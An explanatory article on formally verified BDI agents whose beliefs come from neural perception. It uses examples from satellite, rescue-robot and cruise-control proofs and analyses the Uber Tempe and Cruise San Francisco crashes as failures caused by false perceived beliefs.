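# Learned perception and the beliefs of formally verified agents

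## What is proved about a verified agent, and where its beliefs come from

An autonomous system is a machine that decides what to do, and when, without waiting for a human operator. Some satellites, inspection robots, unmanned aircraft and cars are autonomous to varying degrees. Because such machines can injure people or wreck expensive equipment, engineers want stronger evidence about their behaviour than testing gives. Formal verification can provide it by proving mathematically that a program meets a precisely stated requirement in every possible run. Nobody can verify a whole robot moving about in the world this way, but researchers can put the important decisions into a small separate program, write it in a style that suits proof, and verify that. The value of the proof then depends on the information the program receives, and more and more of that comes from neural networks, which make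 mistakes.

### From sensor to decision

In a system of this kind, sensors such as cameras and laser scanners produce streams of numbers. Perception software, today often a neural-network classifier, uses them to identify what is present, such as a pedestrian, a storage drum or a doorway. These parts, together with any software that merges data from several sensors, form the perception layer. An abstraction engine turns continuous readings into discrete statements, such as "there is an obstacle ahead". The decision-making program, the agent, uses these statements to pick an action, and a control system carries it out by setting motors or valves. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives the example of an unmanned aircraft. Its autopilot can fly to a chosen destination, and the agent intervenes only when the destination has to change or a fault occurs.

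The agents are BDI agents, programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (plans they have committed to). These psychological terms name data structures. A belief is a statement that the agent holds as true, correctly or not, and tests in its plans. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) define beliefs as the agent's "possibly incomplete, possibly incorrect" information about itself and its surroundings.

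They write their agents in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language in which every plan has the form *trigger : guard ← body*. Here is one from a satellite that has to keep its place in a formation:

```
+broken(X) : { B repairable(X, with(Y)),
               ~B aborted(thruster_failure),
               ~B fixed(X) }  ←  perf(Y)
```

The trigger is a new belief that thruster X is broken. The guard lists conditions on the agent's other beliefs: there is a repair Y for this thruster, the satellite has not aborted its manoeuvre because of a thruster failure, and X has not already had its repair. In the notation, B means "believes" and ~ means "not". If all the conditions hold, the agent performs Y, which in this program means switching the thruster to its second fuel line.

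The belief *broken(X)* is derived from a pressure reading. A healthy thruster might report 65.3, but the agent doesn't use the raw number. Instead, the abstraction engine adds *broken(X)* when the output fuel pressure drops below 1 and removes it when the pressure is above 1. When switching fuel lines, the engine sets the valves, waits, and deletes *broken(X)* without checking the pressure again. If the pressure is still low, the next reading restores the belief. So the agent's beliefs are wrong for a short time after a failed repair, even if the sensor is perfect.

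### What the model checker explores

The proofs use model checking, which automatically explores every possible run of a program to test whether a property holds in all of them. The tool is AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), an extension of a model checker for Java programs. It runs the agent on a modified Java virtual machine, which keeps track of the points where execution could have gone another way, then returns to them and tries the alternatives. AJPF works on the agent's own code, whereas many model checkers need somebody to write a simplified model of the program first.

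Users state the property in temporal logic. The operator □ means "always", at all future moments, and ◇ means "eventually", at some future moment. AJPF adds operators for the agent's beliefs (B), goals (G), intentions (I) and actions (A). Fisher and his co-authors turned a rule about air traffic control clearance for an unmanned aircraft into □(B taxiing → B taxiClearanceGiven), which means that whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance.

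An agent does nothing interesting without input, so the checker needs a stand-in for the rest of the system. This is usually a small Java program that adds and removes beliefs at random. Each random choice splits the search, and AJPF follows every branch. Dennis's later keynote paper *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, which has the same title as the 2013 article, illustrates this with an agent that has only two plans: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow the path if it believes there is one. The property to check is that the agent will try to stop if it believes there is an obstacle. Each of the two beliefs can be present or absent, so there are four cases to check.

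| Beliefs the agent receives | Obstacle plan has priority | Path plan has priority |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No plan applies | No plan applies |
| Obstacle | Stops | Stops |
| Path | Follows the path | Follows the path |
| Obstacle and path | Stops | Follows the path (violation) |

A tester who tried an obstacle alone, then a path alone, would see both versions behave correctly. The checker also tests the last row and returns the failing run. Dennis describes this as typical of the errors the approach finds, in which the programmer has not correctly specified what should happen when several events coincide.

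Verifying larger agents gives the same sort of result but takes more computation. Dennis and her colleagues had already tested their satellite code on a physical test rig and in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent inserted hardware failures. Model checking still found situations that needed extra plans, such as when the satellite learns of a broken thruster after it has already aborted, or when a repaired thruster reports a fault again. With no thruster failures allowed, one check covered 33 states in ten seconds. When any of three thrusters could fail, a check covered 16,609 states and took an hour and nineteen minutes. In most experiments, the team therefore had to restrict which beliefs the agent could receive, and they published the restrictions beside each result.

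### Why the proof is about beliefs

A conventional safety proof aims to show □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace this with □B¬bad, which they paraphrase as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". They likewise change progress requirements from ◇good to ◇B good.

The formula and the sentence differ slightly. Read literally, □B¬bad requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is the case. The sentence requires only that the agent never believe that something bad is the case, which would be written □¬B bad. An agent with no belief either way satisfies the sentence but not the formula. Both versions concern only the agent's beliefs, not the state of the world. AJPF's published syntax allows B only in front of a simple statement, so a user can directly enter only the weaker version.

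One practical reason for the change is that no model of the real world is exact, so no proof can establish for certain what an action will do. Even with a detailed model, any guarantee would rest on assumptions about physics and hardware, and these would be hidden in the model's code, where the people relying on the proof would not find them. Dennis and her colleagues would rather prove less, limiting the proof to the agent, and state their assumptions about everything else as explicit premises.

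The other reason Fisher and colleagues give is a comparison with how we judge people. We regard people as behaving safely if they take account of all the information they have and competently make the safest choice they can see. On this view, verification should rule out an agent that chooses an option it believes to be dangerous, which is different from an agent that causes harm because its information was wrong. They also argue that this would help with certification. Safety assessments of aircraft usually just assume that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, but with a BDI agent an assessor can examine the choices themselves.

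The practical reason is hard to dispute. The argument from human conduct is weaker than it looks, because it settles only who or what was at fault, and a regulator also has to care how often people get hurt. The comparison is also incomplete, since licensing authorities test a driver's eyesight as well as the driver's judgement. Fisher and his co-authors acknowledge this. They divide the old question of whether the system is correct into whether it makes correct choices given its beliefs and how accurate and reliable those beliefs are. Their article addresses only the choices.

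### How false beliefs get in

When a belief comes from a fuel-pressure threshold, its accuracy is mostly a question of instrument engineering. The question is much harder when the belief comes from a neural classifier. Given an image, a typical classifier computes a number for each class it knows, then reports the class with the highest number as its label and that number as its score, such as "pedestrian, 0.83". A Gwendolen guard tests whether a belief is present and cannot use the score directly, so some rule has to turn the score into a yes or a no. Whether the score can be trusted as a probability is a separate question.

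In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) surveyed 98 papers and found only eight that explicitly built learned sensing into a BDI agent. They found no framework for connecting advanced learned sensing to the popular BDI languages. They caution that converting a network's output into a belief is "non-trivial" because networks can be unreliable or overconfident. Separate research communities have mostly developed verified agents and learned perception.

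A perception layer can miss something that is present, or raise a false alarm by reporting something that is absent. Suppose the obstacle and path agent described earlier has its priorities set correctly, and there is a barrel on the path. If the classifier misses the barrel, the agent receives only the belief that there is a path, and follows it into the barrel. The verified property still holds, because it concerns an agent that believes there is an obstacle, and this agent never did. If the classifier reports a barrel on an empty path, the agent stops unnecessarily, and the property holds in this case too.

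The checker covers every true/false combination of the two beliefs, so the proof holds even when perception is wrong, but it offers no protection against perception errors. A conclusion about barrels requires a further premise, such as the correct-sensor assumption that the agent believes a given fact if and only if that fact is true.

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, fitted a small wheeled robot for nuclear inspection with a separate safety agent. The system is simple enough that one can inspect every step from sensor to action. The requirement is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. A laser scanner measures distances, and a few lines of Java add the belief *too_close* if the smallest is below 0.05 metres. The agent's only plan is to respond to *too_close* by sending the stop command and then adding the belief *stopped*. Another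 program intercepts the navigation software's speed commands and replaces them with zero once the stop signal arrives. The team separately verified a model of this program's logic in the programming language Dafny.

AJPF verified □(B too_close → ◇B stopped). AJPF cannot express deadlines, so the requirement's "immediately" became "eventually". The belief *stopped* comes from the agent's own plan, not from a wheel sensor, so the property would hold even if the robot's wheels kept turning. The belief *too_close* is only as accurate as the scanner. The extract of the verification environment printed in the paper generates *stopped* at random but never generates *too_close*. If the full environment does the same, the agent never believes *too_close* and the property holds trivially.

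The researchers acknowledge most of this, writing that the verification "does not account for perception errors, message delays, or actuator uncertainties". They also tested the robot in a laboratory, where they shifted cones and barrels from their mapped positions and moved some while it drove. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. These tests provide evidence about the scanner and the wheels, but only for the obstacles and room the team used.

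### The approach in current work

Dividing the work between learned perception and a verified agent is an established recommendation. Dennis and Fisher teach it in their 2023 textbook, *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, with worked examples ranging from satellites to unmanned aircraft. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose it in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores. A BDI agent makes the executive decisions, partly because AJPF can check the code that will run, and neural networks do narrower jobs such as classifying camera images. The agent therefore bases its decisions on beliefs that originate in the networks.

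Their design does let people catch a false belief. In one example, a rover turns away from waypoint B because it has interpreted its sensor data as an obstacle. If an operator asks why, the rover can report that belief and attach a picture of the supposed obstacle for the operator to check. This check happens only after the rover has acted, and only if somebody asks.

Systems that no longer use a BDI language have the same dependence. In *LEAP* (2026), a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, queries depth estimates and object outlines computed from camera images and states its beliefs about the scene. The software writes those beliefs as facts in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and the robot executes only commands that pass a check against them. If a command fails, the model can look again or revise its beliefs. A command can still pass on the basis of a wrong depth estimate, because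 the check treats every belief as a fact.

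## A search-and-rescue robot whose proof assumes correct sensors

Dennis and colleagues state the correct-sensor assumption most plainly in their simplest example, a robot that searches rubble for a survivor. The program is short enough that a reader can follow the whole argument from the robot's beliefs to a conclusion about the survivor, and see which step fails if the robot perceives something incorrectly.

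The scenario comes from RoboCup Rescue, a standard test problem for mobile robots. An earthquake has brought down buildings, and the robot searches a three-by-three grid, one square at a time, for a human in the rubble. Its sensor should report a human if and only if the human and the robot are in the same square.

### How the robot searches

The robot has the goal *leave*, which means reaching a state in which it believes it can leave the area. Two of its plans do most of the work:

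```
+!leave : { B at(X,Y), ~B human(X,Y), ~B area_empty,
            B unchecked(X1,Y1) }
       ←  +empty(X,Y), -at(X,Y), +at(X1,Y1), move_to(X1,Y1)

+!leave : { B at(X,Y), B human(X,Y) }  ←  +found
```

The upper plan applies when the robot has no belief that there is a human in its square and other squares remain unchecked. The robot then records its square as empty, based only on the absence of a report, and goes to an unchecked one. The lower plan applies when the robot believes there is a human in its square, and adds the belief *found*. This belief causes the robot to send a message to another robot, which lifts rubble, and then to conclude that it can leave. If the robot has recorded every square as empty, it deduces *area_empty* and also concludes that it can leave.

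The environment that Dennis and colleagues wrote for the model checker does not keep track of where a human is. Whenever the agent asks for its perceptions, the environment reports either a human or no human, and AJPF explores both possibilities. Under these arbitrary reports, AJPF verified

□(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

In words, whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. AJPF also verified a property about how thoroughly the robot searches:

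□¬B human → (◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2))

If the robot never believes that it sees the human, then for each of the nine squares, it eventually believes that it is in that square. Both properties hold for a robot with a useless sensor, because the checker simulated a sensor that reports at random.

### From the robot's beliefs to the human

To conclude that the robot really finds the human, Dennis and colleagues define the following statements:

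- **found_human**: the robot believes it sees the human, and they are in the same square.
- **correct_sensors**: B human ⟺ the robot and the human are in the same square.
- **correct_movement**: for every square, □(B at(X,Y) ⟺ at(robot,X,Y)).

The theorem is that if correct_sensors always holds, correct_movement holds and the human stays in one square throughout, then the robot eventually finds the human (◇found_human).

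The argument depends on whether the robot ever believes it sees the human. If it does, the left-to-right direction of correct_sensors (belief implies presence) implies that the human is in the robot's square at that moment, so found_human is true. This case requires neither correct_movement nor a stationary human.

Now suppose the robot never believes that it sees the human. Then, by the thoroughness property, at some moment the robot believes it is in the human's square. The robot really is there by correct_movement, and the human is there too because the human has not moved. But correct_sensors, read from right to left (presence implies belief), implies that the robot believes it sees the human, which contradicts the supposition. So this case cannot occur, and the robot always finds the human.

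Dennis and colleagues used the Logics Workbench, an automatic theorem prover, to prove this deduction for the nine squares. They gave the prover each statement as a single symbol: *bh* for "the robot believes it sees the human", *ah00* for "the human is at (0,0)", and *ar00* for "the robot is at (0,0)". Only correct_sensors connects *bh* to the symbols for positions, so without that assumption nothing follows about whether the robot finds anyone.

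The movement premise also has a problem. The plan above adds the belief *at(X1,Y1)* before it issues the command to move there, so correct_movement, read literally, is false during every move, even if the motors are perfect. It holds only if moves take no time or if one ignores the time between adding the belief and arriving.

### What a false alarm and a miss do

A false alarm violates correct_sensors read from left to right. Suppose the human is at (2,2) and the sensor wrongly reports one at (0,1). The searcher adds the belief *found*, sends the lifting robot to (0,1) and concludes that it can leave, perhaps before it has searched (2,2). The lifting robot believes the message without checking it. It drives to (0,1) and lifts rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. It then carries out *lift(human)*, and its program adds the belief that it has the human and, from that, the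 belief that the human is free.

The researchers proved a property of a team with a simpler lifting robot, which believes the human is free after moving some rubble. If messages always arrive, then whenever the searcher believes it has found the human, the lifter eventually believes the human is free. This property would hold here too, even though the human would still be under the rubble at (2,2).

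A missed detection breaks the right-to-left reading. When the robot is in the human's square but receives no report, it records the square as empty and moves on. It never comes back, because its plans send it only to unchecked squares. If there is no false alarm, it records all nine squares as empty and leaves. The property about leaving still holds, because the robot believes the area is empty.

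Some invented error rates show how much this could matter. Suppose the human is equally likely to be in any of the nine squares, and the robot visits each square once unless it stops early. The sensor misses the human with probability 0.05 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.02 in each empty square, and the errors are independent. If the human is in the *k*-th square on the route, the robot has to get through *k* − 1 empty squares without a false alarm and then detect the human, which has probability 0.98^(k−1) × 0.95. Averaged over the nine positions, the probability of truly finding the human is

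(0.95 / 9) × (1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98⁸) ≈ 0.877

| How the search ends | Probability | Property about leaving |
|---|---|---|
| The robot finds the human | 0.877 | Holds |
| The robot reports a human in an empty square | 0.080 | Holds |
| The robot concludes that the area is empty | 0.043 | Holds |

False alarms spoil nearly twice as many searches as misses do, even though the false-alarm rate is less than half the miss rate, because the robot has only one chance to miss the human but up to eight chances to raise a false alarm. On a six-by-six grid with the same sensor, the chance of finding the human falls to about 68%, and the robot reports a human in an empty square in about 29% of searches.

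An engineer might change the perception layer so that it reports a human only after two positive readings in the same square. If errors are independent, this raises the miss rate to about 0.098 but cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.0004, and the robot finds the human with probability 0.90. Accepting a single positive reading out of two would lower that probability to 0.85. Two readings of the same rubble by the same camera are unlikely to be independent, so the real differences would probably be smaller. The agent's code and proof are the same in every version, so the proof doesn't help the engineer choose between them.

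### A car that accelerates only if it believes it is safe

Dennis and colleagues apply the method to adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed while keeping a safe distance from the car in front. For the physics they rely on an existing proof. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, proved that any number of cars on a straight highway with any number of lanes will not collide, provided that each car obeys certain rules. One rule is that a car may accelerate only if

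x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/2B

Here *x* is position and *v* is speed, and the subscripts *f* and *l* mark the following and leading cars. *A* is the maximum acceleration, *B* and *b* are the strongest and weakest emergency braking to allow for, and ε is the longest reaction time. The left side is where the follower would stop if it accelerated fully for time ε and then braked weakly. The right side is where the leader would stop if it braked as hard as possible.

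The agent never sees this inequality. Other software evaluates it and supplies the belief *safe* when it holds. The agent's remaining inputs are whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is accelerating and whether the driver is braking. AJPF tried these inputs in all combinations and verified

□(A accelerate → B safe)

So whenever the car accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. Dennis and colleagues assume, among other things, that the software calculates *safe* correctly.

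Their paper contains an example of how that could go wrong without any sensor fault. The inequality it prints, credited to Loos and colleagues, lacks the term εv_f, the distance the follower covers at its current speed before it reacts. For two cars at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second, a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 5 m/s² for both, the original inequality requires a gap of more than 21.35 metres, and the printed one a gap of more than 0.35 metres. This may be a misprint that never reached the code. But if the software did use the printed version, the agent would believe it was safe half a metre behind another car, and the verified property would still be true.

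The car needs a weaker assumption about its sensors than the rescue robot does. To conclude that the car accelerates only when it really is safe, we need to assume only that the agent never holds the belief *safe* when it is false. If the perception layer wrongly withholds the belief, the car drives more slowly than it could. The physical proof also requires a moving car to brake, not just hold its speed, when the inequality fails. The agent has a plan that brakes when the belief *safe* disappears, but the verified property covers only acceleration.

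### Faulty sensors and percentages

The checker tried every combination of inputs, so it also examined runs in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once. Researchers would usually call this an over-approximation, meaning that the search includes situations that cannot occur. Including them takes more computing time but does not weaken the result. Dennis and colleagues are not sure the label fits, because a malfunctioning sensor might send such contradictory information.

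If it can, those runs are possible and the proof rightly includes them. They show only that the agent follows its rule when its inputs are contradictory, and the search doesn't cover every fault. In the satellite experiments, the researchers treated reasoning as instantaneous and let inputs change only when the agent acted, so they didn't check what happens when a reading changes while the agent is still choosing a plan.

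They also concede that probably nobody will be able to guarantee correct sensor data, although a sensor may well come with a measured reliability. They would therefore like to prove theorems with percentages in them, for example that if sensors are right 98% of the time and actions succeed equally often, then in 97% of cases the agent will never believe it has reached a bad state. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) likewise argues for probabilistic model checking because an agent's decisions depend on uncertain sensor data.

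As worded, though, the hoped-for theorem's conclusion is still about a belief. The rescue robot's 0.877 is the probability of a fact, and calculating it requires relating the sensor's reports to where the human is. A single figure for correctness is also too coarse, because a sensor that never reports a human is right in eight of the nine squares, or 89% of the time, even though it never finds anyone.

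### Whether it helps to state a false premise

The rescue robot is a good test of Dennis and colleagues' defence of explicit premises. They could have put a simulated human and a perfect sensor into the checker's environment, and AJPF could then have proved directly that the robot finds the human. The assumption that the human doesn't move best supports stating the premises instead. A programmer who places a simulated human on a grid and never moves them makes this assumption without noticing, but the theorem prover cannot complete the deduction until somebody writes it down.

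The proof requires correct_sensors, an "if and only if", to hold at every moment, and no learned classifier satisfies it. The theorem doesn't cover runs in which this premise is false. Nobody can specify what a human under rubble looks like to a camera the way a manufacturer states a gauge's tolerance, and anyone who assumes □correct_sensors of an image classifier knows from the start that the assumption will eventually fail. The researchers had other systems in mind, though. They write that in many of the situations that interest them, the control system is trusted and the main concern is whether the agent makes the decisions a human operator would.

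The worked example suggests how to settle the disagreement. A search succeeds exactly when every reading up to the discovery is correct, so the sensor premise holds for a whole search with probability 0.877. If the human stays put and the motors work, the theorem guarantees that the robot finds the human whenever the sensor premise holds. A measured probability for that premise is therefore also a minimum probability of finding the human. The premise holds for ten searches in a row with a probability of only about 0.27.

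The defence is right that the proof should state its assumption of correct sensors explicitly, because the assumption identifies the two error rates that somebody has to measure. But the objection also holds, since with a learned detector the theorem alone does not guarantee a rescue. Any guarantee also depends on the measured rates and on the next pile of rubble resembling the ones in the tests.

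Later projects have kept the assumptions explicit and tried to support them separately. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) gives each component of a robot a contract that states its guarantees, and uses AJPF to check a Gwendolen agent against its contract. The movement software tells this agent whether each move succeeded, so the agent does not have to assume that it has arrived. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso et al., 2020) uses Dafny to verify the interface between a rover's agent and its environment. It also uses formal models to generate runtime monitors, which watch for violated assumptions during operation. A proof about the interface can show that the software handles a sensor report correctly, but the report may be wrong.

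## Two road accidents in which a driving system acted on false beliefs

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged one along a San Francisco street. As far as anyone has reported, neither car had a formally verified decision agent, so neither accident counts against a proof. But investigators published what each car's software inferred about the pedestrian from moment to moment and which rules it then applied. Those inferences played the role of beliefs in a BDI agent, and several were false.

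### A pedestrian whose classification kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Uber Volvo was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road ahead, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected her first, and the system's later classifications of her came from lidar, a laser scanner.

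| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
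| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it) and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle, the goal was usually to continue along its lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and started again. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

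Each change therefore discarded the evidence that the woman was walking across the road. At 4.2 seconds, the software classified her as a vehicle with no tracking history and predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds, it had a short history again, but it combined this with the goal it assigned to vehicles and predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. Then the classification changed again. If the software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it could have predicted from her measured speed that she would cross, but it never classified her as one. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks. The car reported no sensor failure during the trip.

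### The rule that delayed braking

At 1.2 seconds, the software mislabeled the person in the car's path as a bicycle, but it now correctly predicted a collision. It still did not brake hard.

Uber had defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If braking within those limits would still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, because its design excluded hard braking that would only soften the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

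Uber said the delay was a precaution against false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for no reason. By that account, its engineers had weakened a decision rule because they didn't trust the beliefs that would trigger it.

A model checker could have exposed this part of the failure without any information about sensors, because Uber's rules violate the requirement that the car brake hard whenever it believes a collision is imminent. The rules would probably satisfy the weaker requirement that the car *eventually* slow down, since the slowdown is due a second later. The Safe-ROS team used this weaker form when AJPF could not express "immediately".

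The earlier false predictions probably contributed more to the collision than the delay did. A car at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop within Uber's two limits, ignoring any lag in the brakes. Based on the distances and speeds in the NTSB's table, the car was about 46 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision, and about 20 metres away at 1.2 seconds. A correct prediction at 2.5 seconds would have left just enough room to stop, but the software predicted a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

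The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised how Uber managed risks that the company knew its software posed. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, to allow for people crossing mid-block, and to brake without the one-second delay. In the company's own simulation, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

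### A frontal collision recorded as a side collision

In San Francisco, the driving system's crucial false belief was about a collision that had just happened. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian at 21.7 mph and threw her into the path of an empty self-driving Cruise car. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's report and a companion report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into a single timeline.

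The Cruise car had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute. It stopped tracking her about a second after the Nissan hit her, and detected her only intermittently after that. It eventually braked because it had detected occupied space ahead, not because it was tracking a person. It hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

By then, the car's body was hiding most of her from the lidar. According to passages from Exponent's report in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* (2024), the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The tracking data placed her beside the car, so the collision software recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.

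This mattered because of a rule described in Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). After a collision, the software chose whether to stay put or pull over out of traffic. The choice depended on who was involved, how severe the impact seemed and which part of the car it affected. If we keep only the factor that decided the outcome here, the rule amounts to two properties:

□(B side_collision → ◇A pull_over)

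□(B frontal_collision → ¬A pull_over)

The car satisfied both properties. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, as the first property requires, and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The second property held because the software never recorded a frontal collision. The car would also have satisfied a rule against moving when it believes somebody is underneath, had Cruise added one. Koopman reports that Exponent identified no hardware or software failure.

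Two other false beliefs affected what happened. The car's map did not show that it was already in the outermost lane, and Cruise lists this error as contributing to the manoeuvre. The other false belief helped by making the car stop, when it could have travelled up to 100 feet while pulling over. The car never identified a person beneath it, but a wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's leg, and a diagnostic program interpreted the odd wheel speed as a failed sensor.

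Koopman argues that the car should have waited for a remote operator before moving, since it had recently been tracking a pedestrian who had probably been struck. Such a rule could have worked even though the software was wrong about which side of the car was hit. Cruise's summary of the findings describes the recorded event as a side impact "with the pedestrian", so the software apparently did believe it had hit a person. The rule would leave more robotaxis standing in traffic, for which Cruise had already faced public criticism. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi behaved roughly as Koopman recommends, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). It hit a nine-year-old in Santa Monica, who reported minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane, and a remote agent later directed it to the kerb.

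Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 to 100 million miles. It wrote a software update that it said would have kept the car where it was. The company has since closed, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a closing summary from the US road-safety regulator, records that none of Cruise's driving software remains on public roads.

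### A false belief supplied by a person

The nearest match among official investigations from 2026 involves no injury. According to a preliminary NTSB account, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped in January for a school bus that had its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still extended.

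As in San Francisco, the car received a false statement and acted on it. Here, though, the car first responded correctly, and a human then gave it the false information. A proof that the car never passes a bus it believes to be loading would have held throughout. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Reports of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses continued after a recall in December 2025. Federal regulators were investigating in November 2026 whether the company's software fix had worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

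The two crashes in the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* are a weaker parallel. In both, Ford cars hit stationary vehicles at highway speed while their drivers were supposed to be watching the road. The NTSB identified the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash as the driver's distraction and impairment by alcohol.

### How several sensors produce one object

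Uber's car carried one lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. Engineers combine data from different types of sensor, a technique called sensor fusion, because each type has different weaknesses. A camera records appearance in detail but measures distance poorly. Lidar measures position and shape precisely. Radar measures distance and speed well and works in the dark, but gives only a rough idea of shape. In Tempe, the pedestrian became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, more than three seconds after radar had detected her.

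Fusion software first converts all the reports to a common time and set of coordinates. It then decides which reports belong to the same object, a step called association. The software usually keeps a track for each object, predicts where that object should be, and assigns each new report to the track whose prediction it fits best. A report that fits no track starts a new one, and the software deletes a track that receives no reports for long enough. Mistakes in association can merge two people into one object or split one person into several brief objects. In Tempe, the software treated the first lidar detection as a new object, although radar had detected the same woman 0.4 seconds earlier.

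Once the software has assigned reports to the same track, it combines them, giving more weight to the more precise sensor. Suppose lidar measures an object's distance as 30.2 metres with a typical error of 0.1 metres, and radar measures it as 31.0 metres with a typical error of 0.5. Weighting each measurement by the inverse square of its error gives 30.23 metres, close to the lidar figure. Uber's scheme also prioritised some sensors over others, and more recent detections over older ones.

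Deciding whether a pedestrian is present at all is harder than estimating position. The software has to weigh evidence, and the answer depends on how the sensors' errors are related. Suppose that in a certain kind of situation a pedestrian is present 1 time in 1,000, so the odds are 1 to 999. The camera reports a pedestrian in 80% of the situations where there is one and in 4% of those where there is not. Its report is therefore 20 times as likely when a pedestrian is present, which multiplies the odds by 20. Radar gives a matching report in 50% of situations with a pedestrian and 5% of those without, so its report, taken alone, multiplies the odds by 10.

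| How radar errors relate to camera errors | Factor for radar | Final odds | Probability of a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 200 to 999 | 16.7% |
| Partly shared | 3 | 60 to 999 | 5.7% |
| Radar adds nothing to the camera | 1 | 20 to 999 | 2.0% |

The bottom row could arise if most of the camera's false alarms come from litter bins about as tall as a person. The radar's overall false-alarm rate is 5%, but bins may reflect radar as well as people do. If the radar responds to 50% of the bins that the camera mistakes for people, its agreement with the camera is no evidence that the object is a person. Engineers therefore have to measure how often the radar agrees with the camera when the camera is wrong, which they can't infer from the radar's overall error rate. For the same reason, voting over several frames helps little if the same bin is in every frame.

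Shared causes matter just as much for misses. Two sensors that each miss 5% of pedestrians will both miss the same pedestrian 1 time in 400 if their errors are independent, and up to 1 time in 20 if they are not. A parked van can block every sensor on the car at once, and heavy rain weakens both cameras and lidar. A more unusual shared cause is interference between sensors. Uber's test cars ran with Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off. After the crash, Uber had to change the frequency of its own radars before it could use both systems together, because its radars and Volvo's interfered with each other.

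Even if the errors are independent, five in six joint reports in this example are false. A car that braked hard for each one would brake needlessly five times for every real pedestrian, which makes Uber's worry about false alarms easier to understand.

After the impact in San Francisco, the lidar had mostly lost the pedestrian, but her feet and lower legs stayed visible to a wide-angle side camera until the car's final stop. Exponent found that the software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Shared error does not explain this failure, because the camera supplied useful evidence and the software didn't connect it with the person the car had just hit.

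### Errors of identity, existence and history

An error of identity gives a real object the wrong label, as when Uber's software called the pedestrian a bicycle. A proof over beliefs can limit the damage if the team requires the agent to respond to an object in its path in the same way whatever its label. The model checker would then try "vehicle", "bicycle", "pedestrian" and "other" in turn and report any label for which the car fails to brake. In Tempe, this requirement would have helped only once the software placed the object in the car's path. Before that, the label had already distorted the pedestrian's predicted path inside the perception layer, which the agent's proof does not cover.

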